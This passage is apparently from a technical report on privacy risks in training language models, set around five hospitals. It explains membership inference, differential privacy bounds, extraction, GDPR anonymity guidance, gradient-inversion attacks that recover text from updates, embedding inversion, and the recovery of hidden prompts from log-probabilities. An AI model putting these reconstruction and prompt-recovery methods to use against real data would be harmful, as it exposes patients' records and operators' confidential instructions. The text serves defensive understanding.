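### How often a positive result is right

With a TPR of 12.42 percent at an FPR of 1 percent, most positive results can still be wrong if few of the people tested were in the training data. Suppose an attacker has records of 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in the training data. The attack correctly flags about 12 of the 100 members and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 others, so only about 11 percent of its positive results are right.

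The researchers tested the attack on equal numbers of members and non-members, and about 93 percent of positives were right. In the clinic example, the same would be true for a relative who already thinks there is an even chance that someone attended. Screening a whole city for the clinic's patients would produce mostly false accusations, which could also do harm. A positive result multiplies the odds of membership by about 12 in both cases, but the final probability depends on what the attacker knew before.

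### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits every possible attack, whereas tests against known attacks cannot show that a better one would fail. To be differentially private, a training algorithm must use randomness, so that the same data could produce many different models.

Let M be the training algorithm, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

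Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With a small ε, adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of getting any particular kind of model. δ is a small allowance for exceptions, such as one in ten billion.

This definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Any attack says "member" for some models and "non-member" for others. Let S be the set of models for which it says "member", and suppose that D contains the candidate record and D′ doesn't. The TPR is then Pr[M(D) ∈ S], the FPR is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], and the definition becomes

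TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The bound holds regardless of the attacker's computing power or knowledge of the other records. At ε = 1 and an FPR of 1 percent, the TPR cannot exceed about 2.7 percent. If 1 candidate in 100 is a member, fewer than 3 percent of positive results are correct, compared with 11 percent for the attack on Llama.

### What Gboard's guarantee limits

The limit weakens quickly as ε grows. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) describes how Google came to use differential privacy for Gboard, its phone keyboard. In 2022, Gboard's Spanish model for Spain became the first production neural network trained directly on user data with an announced differential privacy guarantee (ε = 8.9, δ = 10⁻¹⁰).

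Since e^8.9 is about 7,332, the formula gives an upper limit of 7,332 percent on the TPR at an FPR of 1 percent, which is no restriction. Applying the definition with D and D′ swapped gives a limit of 99.99 percent, which is hardly better. The guarantee is more restrictive for an attacker who can tolerate very few false positives. At an FPR of one in 100,000, the TPR is at most about 7 percent.

This does not mean the model had almost no protection, because the pair (8.9, 10⁻¹⁰) is only one way to summarise the noise used in training, and it suits extremely rare events better than an FPR of 1 percent. Google also reported the guarantee as ρ = 0.81 under a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy. If one person's data can shift a result by at most Δ, and training adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of standard deviation σ to hide the shift, then ρ = Δ²/(2σ²).

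For ρ = 0.81, Δ/σ = √1.62, or about 1.273. If the whole training process behaves like one such Gaussian mechanism, the best possible attack must decide whether a number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on 1.273, both with a standard deviation of 1. To keep the FPR at 1 percent, the attacker says "member" only above 2.326. That threshold is 1.053 standard deviations above the centre of the second curve, and 14.6 percent of that curve lies beyond it, so the TPR can be at most about 15 percent. Without the Gaussian assumption, ρ = 0.81 alone could allow a somewhat higher TPR.

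The hard-token attack reached 12.42 percent against an unprotected Llama model, which is below the 15 percent limit, so the guarantee would not have ruled out an attack that successful. The comparison is loose because the limit applies to the most exposed user, while 12.42 percent is an average over many notes. Xu and Zhang note that privately trained models may leak less than their worst-case guarantees allow.

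Google later improved the Spanish model's ε to 5.37 and then to 3.42. By February 2024, all of Gboard's neural next-word models had differential privacy guarantees, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. A Portuguese model for Brazil had one of the strongest, which again limits an attack's true-positive rate to about 2.7 percent at an FPR of 1 percent. That guarantee required more than 12,000 phones in every training round, and no phone could take part more than twice in 2,000 rounds. Five hospitals training a model together have far fewer participants.

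### Private gradient descent

The usual way to train with differential privacy changes ordinary gradient descent in two places and adds some bookkeeping.

1. **Clip.** The algorithm draws a random batch of b notes, computes the gradient g for each note separately, and replaces it with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is its length. This shortens any gradient longer than C to exactly C.
2. **Add noise.** It sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, divides by b, and takes a step.
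3. **Account.** It keeps track of the privacy cost of all the steps together.

With C = 1, a very unusual note whose gradient has length 20 has that gradient scaled down to length 1. Adding or removing any single note then changes the sum by at most 1, and the noise obscures a change of that size. The guarantee requires both clipping and noise, because without clipping a single note could change the sum by more than any fixed amount of noise could obscure.

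The accounting is simplest if every step uses all the notes. Each step then adds ρ = 1/(2σ²) to the total privacy loss. With σ = 10, one step adds 0.005 and a hundred steps add 0.5. Random batches add less per step because any given note is usually absent, and software computes the total. Training for longer therefore requires either more noise per step or a weaker guarantee. The noise in the average gradient is σC/b, so larger batches reduce it, but they need more computation. Google Research's *VaultGemma* also lists less stable training among the drawbacks.

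Jawad and colleagues tested this defence by fine-tuning GPT-2 on 15,000 clinical notes. Their attack had an AUC of 0.82 without the defence and about 0.5 at every privacy level tested, from ε = 0.22 to ε = 6.37. In a separate experiment, the attack did no better than guessing even at ε = 100, a guarantee too weak to have practical meaning. The attack may have failed there partly because the model learned less. On a test of medical questions, GPT-2's accuracy was 48.0 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 32.4 percent after private fine-tuning at ε = 100.

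### Notes, patients and hospitals

A differential privacy guarantee protects one unit of data, and its ε means little unless the developer says what the unit is. Clipping the gradient of each note protects single notes. If a patient has 20 notes, the general rule for groups multiplies ε by 20, so an ε of 1 for each note becomes 20 for the patient, which is too weak a bound to be useful. To protect patients, a hospital has to clip the combined contribution of all of a patient's notes. Gboard protects users this way by limiting the size of each phone's whole update.

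Hiding whether a whole hospital had taken part would be far harder. Each of five equal hospitals contributes a fifth of the average, and enough noise to hide that much would ruin the model. The five hospitals should therefore aim to protect individual patients. Even this is complicated when a patient has been to both hospitals A and B, because each would limit that patient's contribution separately, and they could not find the overlap without comparing their patient lists in some form.

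### Who adds the noise

Federated learning allows noise to enter at different points. Suppose that n participants want a total with noise of standard deviation σ.

| Form | Who adds noise | Whom the participants must trust | Noise in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | The server, once | The server | σ |
| Local | Each participant, in full | Nobody else | σ√n |
| Distributed | Each participant, a share of σ/√n | The cryptography, and enough of the other participants | σ |

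Gboard uses the central form of differential privacy, in which the server adds the noise. This protects users from anyone who sees the resulting models, but not from the server. For two of the models, Google also used secure aggregation to hide individual updates from the server, though users still had to trust the server to add the noise.

If participants add noise locally, before sending anything, none of them has to trust the server. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) applies local noise to what people type into a language model. In training, local noise makes the total much noisier, by a factor of about 2.2 for five hospitals and 100 for 10,000 phones.

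Distributed noise avoids most of this problem. Each hospital adds too little noise to protect its own update, but secure aggregation lets the server see only the total. If hospital E tells the server what noise it added, the server can subtract it, leaving only four fifths of the intended variance. The hospitals can allow for one such defector by each adding noise with standard deviation σ/2 instead of σ/√5, so that any four shares are enough. Both local and distributed noise also make malicious updates harder to detect.

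### VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma, with 1 billion parameters, is the best-known language model with differential privacy throughout pretraining. *VaultGemma* (2025), by Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units. The general rule for groups multiplies ε by the number of copies, so ε could be as high as 14 for a text that appears seven times, and higher for one that many websites have copied.

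The table compares VaultGemma's accuracy, in percent, with that of two models trained without differential privacy.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

The developers conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. The comparison with Gemma 3 doesn't isolate the effect of privacy, because Gemma 3 also benefits from a newer training method and different data. But the gap is too wide for most users to ignore, especially on TriviaQA, which tests knowledge of particular facts.

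The developers also prompted VaultGemma with 50 tokens from each of about a million training sequences and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no memorisation, even when they allowed small differences, whereas every ordinary Gemma model showed some. This kind of test can miss text whose probability under the model is raised but still very low.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found another drawback, which matters more for discharge summaries. They fine-tuned the model GPT-J on Wikipedia articles written after its original training data ended, asked it to write articles on the same topics, and checked its factual claims. On AI topics, 37.7 percent of the claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8 percent after private fine-tuning at ε = 16 and 31.6 percent at ε =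 8. The original model scored 32.9 percent, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 had apparently taught it nothing useful about these topics. The model wrote false statements about what it had failed to learn instead of leaving it out. Ramesh and colleagues report a larger loss of accuracy from private pretraining, which they tested using VaultGemma.

A fact must appear several times in the training data before a model trained with differential privacy learns it. The training algorithm cannot distinguish a rare side effect, which doctors would want the model to learn, from a rare detail about one patient, so it suppresses either one if it appears in only one note.

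Researchers were still using VaultGemma in November 2026, when *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) included it to test whether private pretraining affects what a model later does with sensitive data. VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers only its pretraining data. If the five hospitals fine-tuned it on their notes without differential privacy, the notes would have no such guarantee.

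### Why extraction is a different risk

Differential privacy and membership inference both concern how much a record changes the model. Extraction depends on how likely the model is to output a text, whatever the reason. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, argue that neither risk limits the other. Let p₀ be the probability of guessing a text without a model that trained on it, and p₁ the probability of recovering it with one. They cite an earlier result that differential privacy guarantees

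p₁ ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀) + δ

The limit depends heavily on p₀, as three cases show if δ is negligible.

| Target | p₀ | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 8.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random nine-digit patient number | 1 in a billion | 1 in 370 million | 1 in 136,000 |
| One of 20 equally likely diagnoses | 5% | 12.5% | 99.7% |
| A stock phrase | 50% | 73% | 99.99% |

The guarantee that did nothing against membership inference at a false positive rate of 1 percent still usefully protects a long random number, as long as the number belongs to only one protected unit. It gives a patient's diagnosis almost no protection against someone who has already narrowed it down to 20 possibilities.

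The stock phrase illustrates the central point of Liu, Evans and Xiong, that a model can satisfy a strict privacy guarantee and still output a training text because the text was likely anyway. This is often harmless for privacy but matters more for copyright, because protecting each document separately does little to stop a model from learning a famous passage that thousands of documents quote.

Membership can also be easy to detect for a text that the model will practically never generate. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA had most confidently labelled as members of one model's training data. LiRA was correct for 713 of them, but even the easiest of those to extract would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success.

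Other studies had found that the risks of membership inference and extraction go together. Liu, Evans and Xiong used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on emails from the energy company Enron, and traced the disagreement to the choice of attack. An attack based on plain loss is more likely to flag texts with a high probability, which are also the easiest to extract. Calibration removes the effect of predictability on the score, and with it much of the correlation. A hospital that has tested only for membership inference should therefore test for extraction separately.

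### When is a model anonymous?

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the legal question is whether a model still contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators, answered it in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) after a request from the Irish authority. According to the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

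Regulators decide case by case based on the developer's documentation, which can cover how the developer limited personal data in training and how well the model resists current attacks. The opinion sets no maximum ε or AUC. Under its first criterion, which includes "probabilistic" extraction, a low probability of output helps the developer's case only if it stays low for someone who has the model's weights.

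The opinion's summary mentions extracting and obtaining data, but not membership. Yet anyone who learns that a named person's file helped to train an addiction clinic's model learns something personal about them. *Unwrapping the EDPB's Guidance on AI Models and Data Protection*, a law firm commentary on Mondaq, interprets the first criterion as covering membership inference. Slides from the Board's secretariat (EDPB, 2025) also refer to older guidance on whether anyone can single out a person, link records about them, or infer information about them.

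The Board considers that if a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, and the earlier violation should not make its later use unlawful. If the model still contains personal data, another organisation that wants to use it should check whether the developer obtained the data lawfully.

The Board has since been changing its general approach to anonymity. On July 7, 2026 it adopted a draft, EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which takes account of a September 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court, according to the Maltese regulator's notice, IDPC's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026). The commentator digidata, in *Anonymisation After SRB*, welcomes the draft for accepting that anonymity depends on context but finds the resulting procedure too burdensome. If anonymity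 depends on context, the hospitals' model might be anonymous for an outside user who sees only its answers, but not for hospital B, which has the weights and treats some of the same patients. The public consultation ran until October 30, 2026, according to GRC Report's *EDPB Draws Sharper Lines Around Anonymous Data & AI Web Scraping*, and the Board may still change the text. Until it adopts a final version, the 2024 opinion remains its most specific guidance on AI models.

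## Reconstructing data from updates, embeddings and other shared artefacts

Membership inference and extraction work on a finished model. During federated training, the server receives the update that each hospital computes from its own notes, which reflects those notes more directly than the finished model does. Hospitals and companies often call this arrangement private because they share only the updates, but its privacy depends on how much of a note someone can work out from an update. This section considers honest-but-curious observers, who follow the protocol but study what they receive.

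Concern about reconstructing data from model weights has already affected a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025, *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*). The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information, and that reconstructing another participant's data would be difficult but possible. The project did not continue past the pilot.

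### The exact leak in a linear layer

In the simplest case the server can recover the data exactly. One unit of a linear layer takes an input x, multiplies it by weights w and adds a number b, called the bias, to give z = w · x + b. Let δ be the unit's error, meaning the rate at which the loss changes with z. Raising the first weight slightly changes z in proportion to the first input, while raising the bias changes z one for one. The gradients are therefore

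∂L/∂w = δ · x and ∂L/∂b = δ

and dividing the first by the second gives x.

If the error is 0.2 and the input is (3, 5), the weight gradient is (0.6, 1.0) and the bias gradient is 0.2. A server that sees only those three numbers can recover the input by computing 0.6/0.2 = 3 and 1.0/0.2 = 5. In many networks, a unit outputs zero whenever z is negative. Its gradients are then zero and leak nothing, but one active unit is enough to reveal the input.

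With a batch of two records, dividing the averaged weight gradient by the averaged bias gradient gives a weighted average of the records instead of either one. If the second record is (7, 1) and has an error of 0.6, the averaged weight gradient is (2.4, 0.8), the averaged bias gradient is 0.4, and the server gets (6, 2). The first record counts for a quarter of this result and the second for three quarters, in proportion to their errors. If the second error were −0.1, the weights would be 2 and −1 and the result would be (−1, 9), which lies outside the range spanned by the two records.

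An attacker who computes (6, 2) can't tell from the numbers alone whether they represent a patient or a mixture. A garbled table row can look like any other row, whereas garbled images and sentences look wrong. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with an attack that certifies when it has isolated a single record. The attack recovered table rows exactly from large batches, but it requires the server to send out specially crafted parameters, which an honest-but-curious server does not do.

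A real layer has many units, and each gives a different mixture of the same records. Diana and colleagues cite attacks that use these mixtures to separate the records in batches of up to 200, without tampering. These attacks require the batch to have fewer records than each input has numbers. Images and text usually meet this condition, but a table with 20 columns would limit the batch to fewer than 20 patients.

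### Gradient matching

In 2019 Zhu, Liu and Han proposed a more general attack, which needs no convenient layer. The server knows the model, because it sent the model out, so it can search for data that would have produced the update it received:

1. It starts with a random guess x′, such as an image of pure noise.
2. It runs x′ through the model and computes the gradient that x′ would produce.
3. It measures the distance between that gradient and the observed gradient g.
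4. It changes x′ slightly to reduce the distance, and repeats steps 2 to 4 thousands of times.

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, write the goal as

x̂ = argmin over x′ of ‖∇L(w, x′) − g‖²

where ∇L(w, x′) is the gradient that x′ produces in a model with parameters w. According to Valadi and colleagues, attacks of this kind still have essentially the same objective, with better starting points and extra terms that favour natural-looking images.

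The early demonstrations used small, simple networks, and Valadi and colleagues found much less leakage from modern ones. They gave the attacker the correct labels and, if the network normalised the client's batch, the exact statistics it used. They still concluded that reconstructing images this way is improbable in modern, performance-optimised configurations, even when an update comes from a single image. Of three object detectors, only YOLOv8-nano became vulnerable, and only when participants trained it in a mode meant for running a finished model.

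A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because the search may have failed even though the gradient contained enough information to recover the image. Valadi and colleagues therefore followed a straight line from a random image to the true one and checked, at each step, whether moving towards the true image reduced the distance more than a random move of the same size. Where it doesn't, the distance can't guide the search. The test also exposed a false negative for YOLOv8-nano. The distance varied by only about 10⁻¹⁰ along the line, too little for ordinary single-precision arithmetic, so attacks failed until the researchers used double precision.

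Valadi and colleagues' conclusion excludes attackers who already have a good model of what the images look like. They mention one attack that used such a model to reconstruct full-size images from the gradients of vision transformers. They also tested only images, and leave open whether the result applies to other data, including the tables in the Swedish pilot.

### Recovering text

Text seems harder to recover than images because a search cannot adjust a word gradually, as it can a pixel. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack called GRAB, which addresses this by alternating between two searches. One adjusts the numerical vectors that represent the tokens, as in gradient matching, and the other looks for a better order for the recovered tokens.

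GRAB also works under two training conditions that had weakened earlier attacks. In the first, participants freeze the table of word vectors, so the update no longer shows directly which words occurred. In the second, they use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and so distorts the gradient. GRAB estimates which parts were off while it searches for the text.

Newer attacks exploit the structure of transformers, the networks behind almost all current language models. The first attention layer multiplies every token's vector by a weight matrix. The gradient for this matrix is Zᵀ · G, where each row of Z is the vector of one token in the batch and the matching row of G holds that token's errors. This sums the linear-layer leak over all the tokens, so every column of the gradient is a weighted sum of the token vectors.

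The server can narrow down which tokens went into these mixtures, though it can't read them directly. For example, if a batch has two tokens whose vectors have three numbers each, all mixtures of the two vectors lie on one plane. The server works out the plane from the gradient and checks whether the vector of each token in the model's vocabulary lies on it. The vectors of the two real tokens do, and any other token's vector almost certainly does not. DAGER, an attack from 2024, relies on this test. In general, T tokens whose vectors have d numbers each define a subspace of up to T dimensions. The test works while T is smaller than d. Once T reaches d, the subspace can fill the whole space, in which case every token passes.

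*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) adapted the idea to larger batches. The attack collects tokens that fit the subspace well, assembles them into many candidate sentences, and computes the gradient each would produce. It picks the candidate whose gradient best matches the observed one, subtracts that candidate's contribution, and picks another to match the remainder. Because it compares whole sentences, it is less likely to mix words from different texts.

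*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no test, which even small rounding errors can disrupt. It gradually moves a vector towards the subspaces found in the first 15 layers, then chooses the nearest token. With gradients stored in a common lower-precision format, DAGER recovered nothing, while TIGER still scored 94.5 on batches of four short passages.

The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure the overlap in words or tokens between the reconstruction and the original, regardless of order, on a scale from 0 to 100. These updates contained no added noise.

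| Attack | Model | Texts behind one update | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAB | BERT | 1 sentence | 87.7 |
| GRAB | BERT | 128 sentences | 39.7 |
| DAGER | GPT-J 6B | 8 film reviews, up to 512 tokens each | 69.3 |
| SOMP | GPT-J 6B | 8 film reviews, up to 512 tokens each | 88.4 |
| TIGER | Gemma 3 4B | 8 passages of 16 tokens | 92.2 |
| TIGER | EmbeddingGemma 300M | 16 passages of 16 tokens | 60.3 |

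GRAB's best result was 92.9, under easier conditions than those in the table. The attacks were not all tested on the same texts, so the table is a fair comparison only between DAGER and SOMP. With 16 reviews in the batch, SOMP scored 76.4 and DAGER 31.6 on a stricter measure that accounts for word order. Li and Li call this measure ROUGE-L, but their scores for smaller batches of reviews match the ROUGE-2 scores (for pairs of adjacent words) in their appendix, so it is unclear which measure they used, though SOMP's lead is large in either case.

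TIGER scored lower on EmbeddingGemma because that model is an encoder, in which every token affects every other, so the attack has to find all the tokens at once. GPT-J and Gemma process each token using only the tokens before it, so an attacker can recover a text from left to right, checking each token before going on to the next. On EmbeddingGemma, TIGER often finds the right words in the wrong order. For a single passage of 256 tokens, it scored 64.5 on ROUGE-1 but only 26.5 on ROUGE-L, which rewards correct order.

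### What still defeats these attacks

Large batches protect training text most consistently, because they mix more texts into one gradient. Text length matters less, and DAGER scored 99.2 on GPT-J when the update came from a single film review. GRAB's score for 128 sentences probably overstates what an attacker would learn, because Feng and colleagues compared each original with its best-matching reconstruction, and some words among 128 reconstructions will match by chance. Only 13.6 percent of adjacent word pairs matched in that test. SOMP still recovered some meaningful text from 128 reviews.

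For the five hospitals, the danger depends on how many notes go into each update. If the model's token vectors have 2,560 numbers, five notes of 500 tokens each nearly fill the space. A hospital that trains on 4,000 such notes before sending an update has mixed two million tokens, far more than any of these experiments used. A small hospital with a handful of new notes is much more exposed. Small hospitals also gained the most from federation in the Brazilian study of COVID-19 patients.

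Training for many local steps before sharing an update can give little protection against reconstruction. Li and Li let a participant fine-tune GPT-2 on film reviews for several passes before it sent its update. Text reconstructed by the SOMP attack scored 99.1 on ROUGE-1 after two passes and 95.7 after twenty. Li and Li used small learning rates, which keep the model close to where it started, so the total update still resembles a sum of ordinary gradients. Larger steps might hide more of the data.

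Secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates, has much the same effect as a larger batch. Feng and colleagues treat several participants with a few texts each as equivalent to one participant with all of them. The sum from five hospitals with eight notes each would then be equivalent to an update from one batch of 40 notes, and would not show which hospital each note came from. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) warns that when there are few participants, the sum may still contain enough information for reconstruction.

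Deleting most of the update is a poor defence. Feng and colleagues set the smallest 99 percent of the gradient's entries to zero, and the GRAB attack still scored 85.9 for a single sentence once it ignored the same entries in its own guesses. The deletion harmed the model much more than it harmed the attack, lowering the model's score on a grammar task from 0.77 to 0.45.

Noise is more effective, especially combined with larger batches. Kalikman and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every entry of Gemma's gradients. TIGER's score fell from 98.8 to 71.1 for batches of one passage, and from 92.2 to 19.4 for batches of eight. Each passage contributes only an eighth of the average gradient in the larger batch, so the same noise hides it better. The model's accuracy on a question-answering task hardly changed until the noise was ten times larger, so a hospital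 in that setting could have blocked most of the attack with little loss of accuracy. Encoders needed even less noise. With a standard deviation of 0.00001, TIGER did no better than an older attack on batches of 16.

These experiments do not test differential privacy, which also requires clipping and an account of the total privacy loss. Feng and colleagues did clip the gradients and calculate ε, but even their strongest noise gave an ε of about 2.4 million, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. GRAB still worked at most of their noise levels, but this is no evidence that it would work against differential privacy with a small ε. To stop the server from reconstructing notes, the noise must also be added before the update leaves the hospital, which central differential privacy does not do.

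Noise strong enough to block inversion can also leave the model permanently worse. Ren and Zhang prove that with a fixed learning rate, their bound on the final loss includes a term that grows with the variance of the noise and does not shrink with more training. The term is also proportional to the learning rate, so smaller steps reduce it but slow training. They propose adding noise only at right angles to the true gradient, so each step still goes partly in the right direction. On standard image datasets and chest X-rays, this balanced accuracy and resistance to known attacks better than older defences did.

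### Text embeddings

Hospitals may also share data so they can search it, without training a model together. A text embedding is a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The five hospitals could pool embeddings of their notes so that a doctor at one could find similar cases at the others. This looks safe because nobody can read an embedding directly.

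*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) showed that a pair of trained models can often turn an embedding back into its text. The first model generates a candidate text from the embedding. The attacker then embeds the candidate, and the second model revises it based on how its embedding differs from the target. The attacker repeats this until the two embeddings stop getting closer. In the best case, the method recovered 92 percent of 32-token texts exactly.

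That figure depends heavily on the setting. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated the experiments and got 94 percent in one setting, compared with 92 in the original, but only 4.8 percent in another, compared with 60.9. Longer texts are also much harder to reconstruct. Morris and colleagues' scores on BLEU, which measures overlap in short runs of words, fell from 95.5 for questions of about 16 tokens to 14.5 for news articles cut to 128 tokens, though the kind of text may explain some of the difference.

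The best recent evidence on commercial embeddings comes from *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026), which applied the same method to 800 health-related requests of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces, the method recovered 47.4 percent of the requests exactly for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and 31.6 percent for Mistral's mistral-embed. For general requests, the OpenAI figure was 24.5 percent. The health requests may have been easier because many followed patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...". They are not clinical notes, and a full discharge summary would be far longer. But search systems often split documents into pieces before embedding them, and a short piece containing a diagnosis would be closer to the requests tested. Training the two models for the OpenAI attack took about two and a half days on five graphics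 processors, so the attacker needn't be a large company.

The attacker must generally be able to run the same embedding model or have some texts paired with their embeddings. A newer attack, Zero2Text, described in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), needs no training and no leaked pairs, only the ability to query the embedding model. Hiding which model produced the embeddings may not help much. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) translates embeddings from one model's format into another's without any matching pairs. In two of its tests, the translated embedding was closest to the embedding of the correct text 95 and 99 percent of the time. An attacker could try translating stolen embeddings into a known model's format and inverting them there, although translation errors would make exact recovery less likely.

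### Log-probabilities and hidden states

Some services return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. These depend on the whole prompt, including any part the user can't see, such as the operator's instructions or a patient's record inserted by a hospital's software.

To choose the next token, a model computes a hidden state h, a vector of a few thousand numbers, and gives each token i a score Wᵢ · h, where Wᵢ is a fixed vector for that token. It then scales the scores so that the probabilities add up to 1. The scaling factor is the same for all tokens, so it cancels out when an attacker subtracts one log-probability from another:

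log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (Wᵢ − Wⱼ) · h

Each difference is one linear equation in h. Once the attacker has as many independent equations as h has numbers, they know h up to a fixed linear transformation, even without knowing W. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues estimate in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) that this takes about 4,600 log-probabilities for GPT-3.5 Turbo, instead of one for each of its 100,277 tokens.

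They then trained a model to reconstruct hidden prompts from the hidden states of many successive tokens, since part of a prompt may not affect the answer until later. On test prompts resembling its training data, it recovered 51 percent exactly for Llama 2 Chat, compared with 23 percent for the best earlier method. On two other collections, it recovered 60 percent of requests for code but only 13 percent of conversational prompts. For Llama 3 Instruct, its best result on prompts resembling the training data was 33 percent. Returning only the text of an answer would block this route, unless the service also lets users adjust the odds of individual tokens. In that case, an attacker can work out a token's log-probability by finding how large a boost makes the model choose it.

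The same result applies to shared inference, in which several machines each run some of a model's layers and pass the hidden states to the next machine. Organisations do this when no single machine can hold the model. The machine that runs the last layer has the hidden states that Nazir and colleagues had to reconstruct, so its owner could recover prompts at least as well as they did.

The owners of machines earlier in the chain may learn even more, because their machines receive a separate vector for every token of the prompt. An owner who also has the earlier layers, as anyone can with a public model, can recover the prompt by trial and error. The owner runs each token in the vocabulary through those layers as the first token, keeps the one that reproduces the first hidden state, then does the same for the second token, and so on. This works for models that process text from left to right.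 It does not work for encoders, but *ctELM* (2026) cites research that recovered text from the token-level states of the encoder BERT. Someone without the earlier layers would need another method, such as training an inversion model on their own prompts.

### Adapters

The five hospitals might avoid sending full updates by training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to a large model that stays fixed. The usual adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, B · A, to a weight matrix. If a token vector x has 2,560 numbers and the adapter has rank 8, A reduces x to 8 numbers and B expands those 8 numbers into a longer vector.

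The linear-layer leak still exists, but it is narrower. The gradient for A is Bᵀδ · xᵀ, so for a single token every row is a multiple of x. For a whole note, the eight rows give only eight mixtures of hundreds of token vectors. A real token's vector need not lie in the small subspace these mixtures span, so DAGER's test no longer works. The gradients reveal even less at the very start of training, when B is normally zero. The gradient for A is then zero as well, and the gradient for B depends on x only through the eight numbers A · x.

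Blocking one test doesn't make an adapter safe. Even at rank 8, the A matrix alone has 20,480 entries in each layer, many more than a note has words, and gradient matching could use all of them. The experiments with SOMP and TIGER used gradients of full weight matrices, so their recovery rates don't show whether adapters are safe or unsafe.

A finished adapter carries a different risk, because anyone who has it can run the large model with and without it and compare the probabilities of a note they suspect was in the training data. The hard-token membership attack makes the same comparison between a fine-tuned model and its original. Here, the large model without the adapter is exactly the right reference model.

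### Comparing two versions of a model

Two versions of a model can reveal more than either one alone. If the five hospitals have equal numbers of records, hospital E can multiply the change in the shared model between rounds by five, subtract its own update, and obtain the sum of the other four hospitals' updates. In a federation of two, such as the Swedish pilot, the same method would give each participant the other's exact update unless someone had added noise.

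Deletion creates the same problem for a single patient. Suppose a hospital publishes the average stay of five patients, 6 days. One patient then withdraws, and the hospital publishes a corrected average of 5 days for the remaining four. The total has fallen from 30 days to 20, so the patient who left stayed for 10 days. Nobody could have worked this out from the first average alone.

Neural networks can behave similarly. One way to remove a record's influence that takes little computation is to take a step that reverses its gradient. The old and new versions then differ by the step size times the gradient of one record, which is the easiest case for an attacker. In the linear layer from earlier, a step size of 0.1 would change the weights by (0.06, 0.10) and the bias by 0.02. The attacker doesn't need to know the step size, because it cancels when they divide the weight changes by the bias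 change, again giving (3, 5).

Retraining from scratch without the record hides it better, because a new random start and a new data order change every parameter. An observer who suspects that a particular note was removed can still compare its probability under the two versions. If the old version predicts the note much better, that is evidence that the hospital removed it and that the patient was therefore in the original data.

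Differential privacy helps if the hospital retrains with fresh randomness. The second model does not depend on the deleted record, so the two models together reveal no more about it than the first model's guarantee allows. If the hospital edits the old model instead, the edit depends on the record and needs its own noise. Waiting to delete several records at once would mix their effects, as a larger batch does, but each record would stay in the model for longer.

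## Copying a model's parameters and abilities through its interface

The attacks described so far expose training data or prompts, but an outside user can also try to copy the model itself. Suppose the five hospitals keep the weights of their discharge-summary model on their own machines and sell other hospitals access through an API, which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive answers. A customer who wants to stop paying could try to copy the model's exact parameters, its behaviour, or just its useful abilities.

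The exact parameters are the most valuable, since anyone who has them can run the model, fine-tune it, and test it for memorised notes. A copy with the same behaviour gives the same answers as the original to every prompt, though its parameters may differ. For example, no series of questions could distinguish a network that doubles its input and then triples it from one that triples it and then doubles it. A copy with the same abilities only has to draft summaries about as well as the original, which would satisfy most customers, and may word every one of them differently.

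### Learning an ability from written answers

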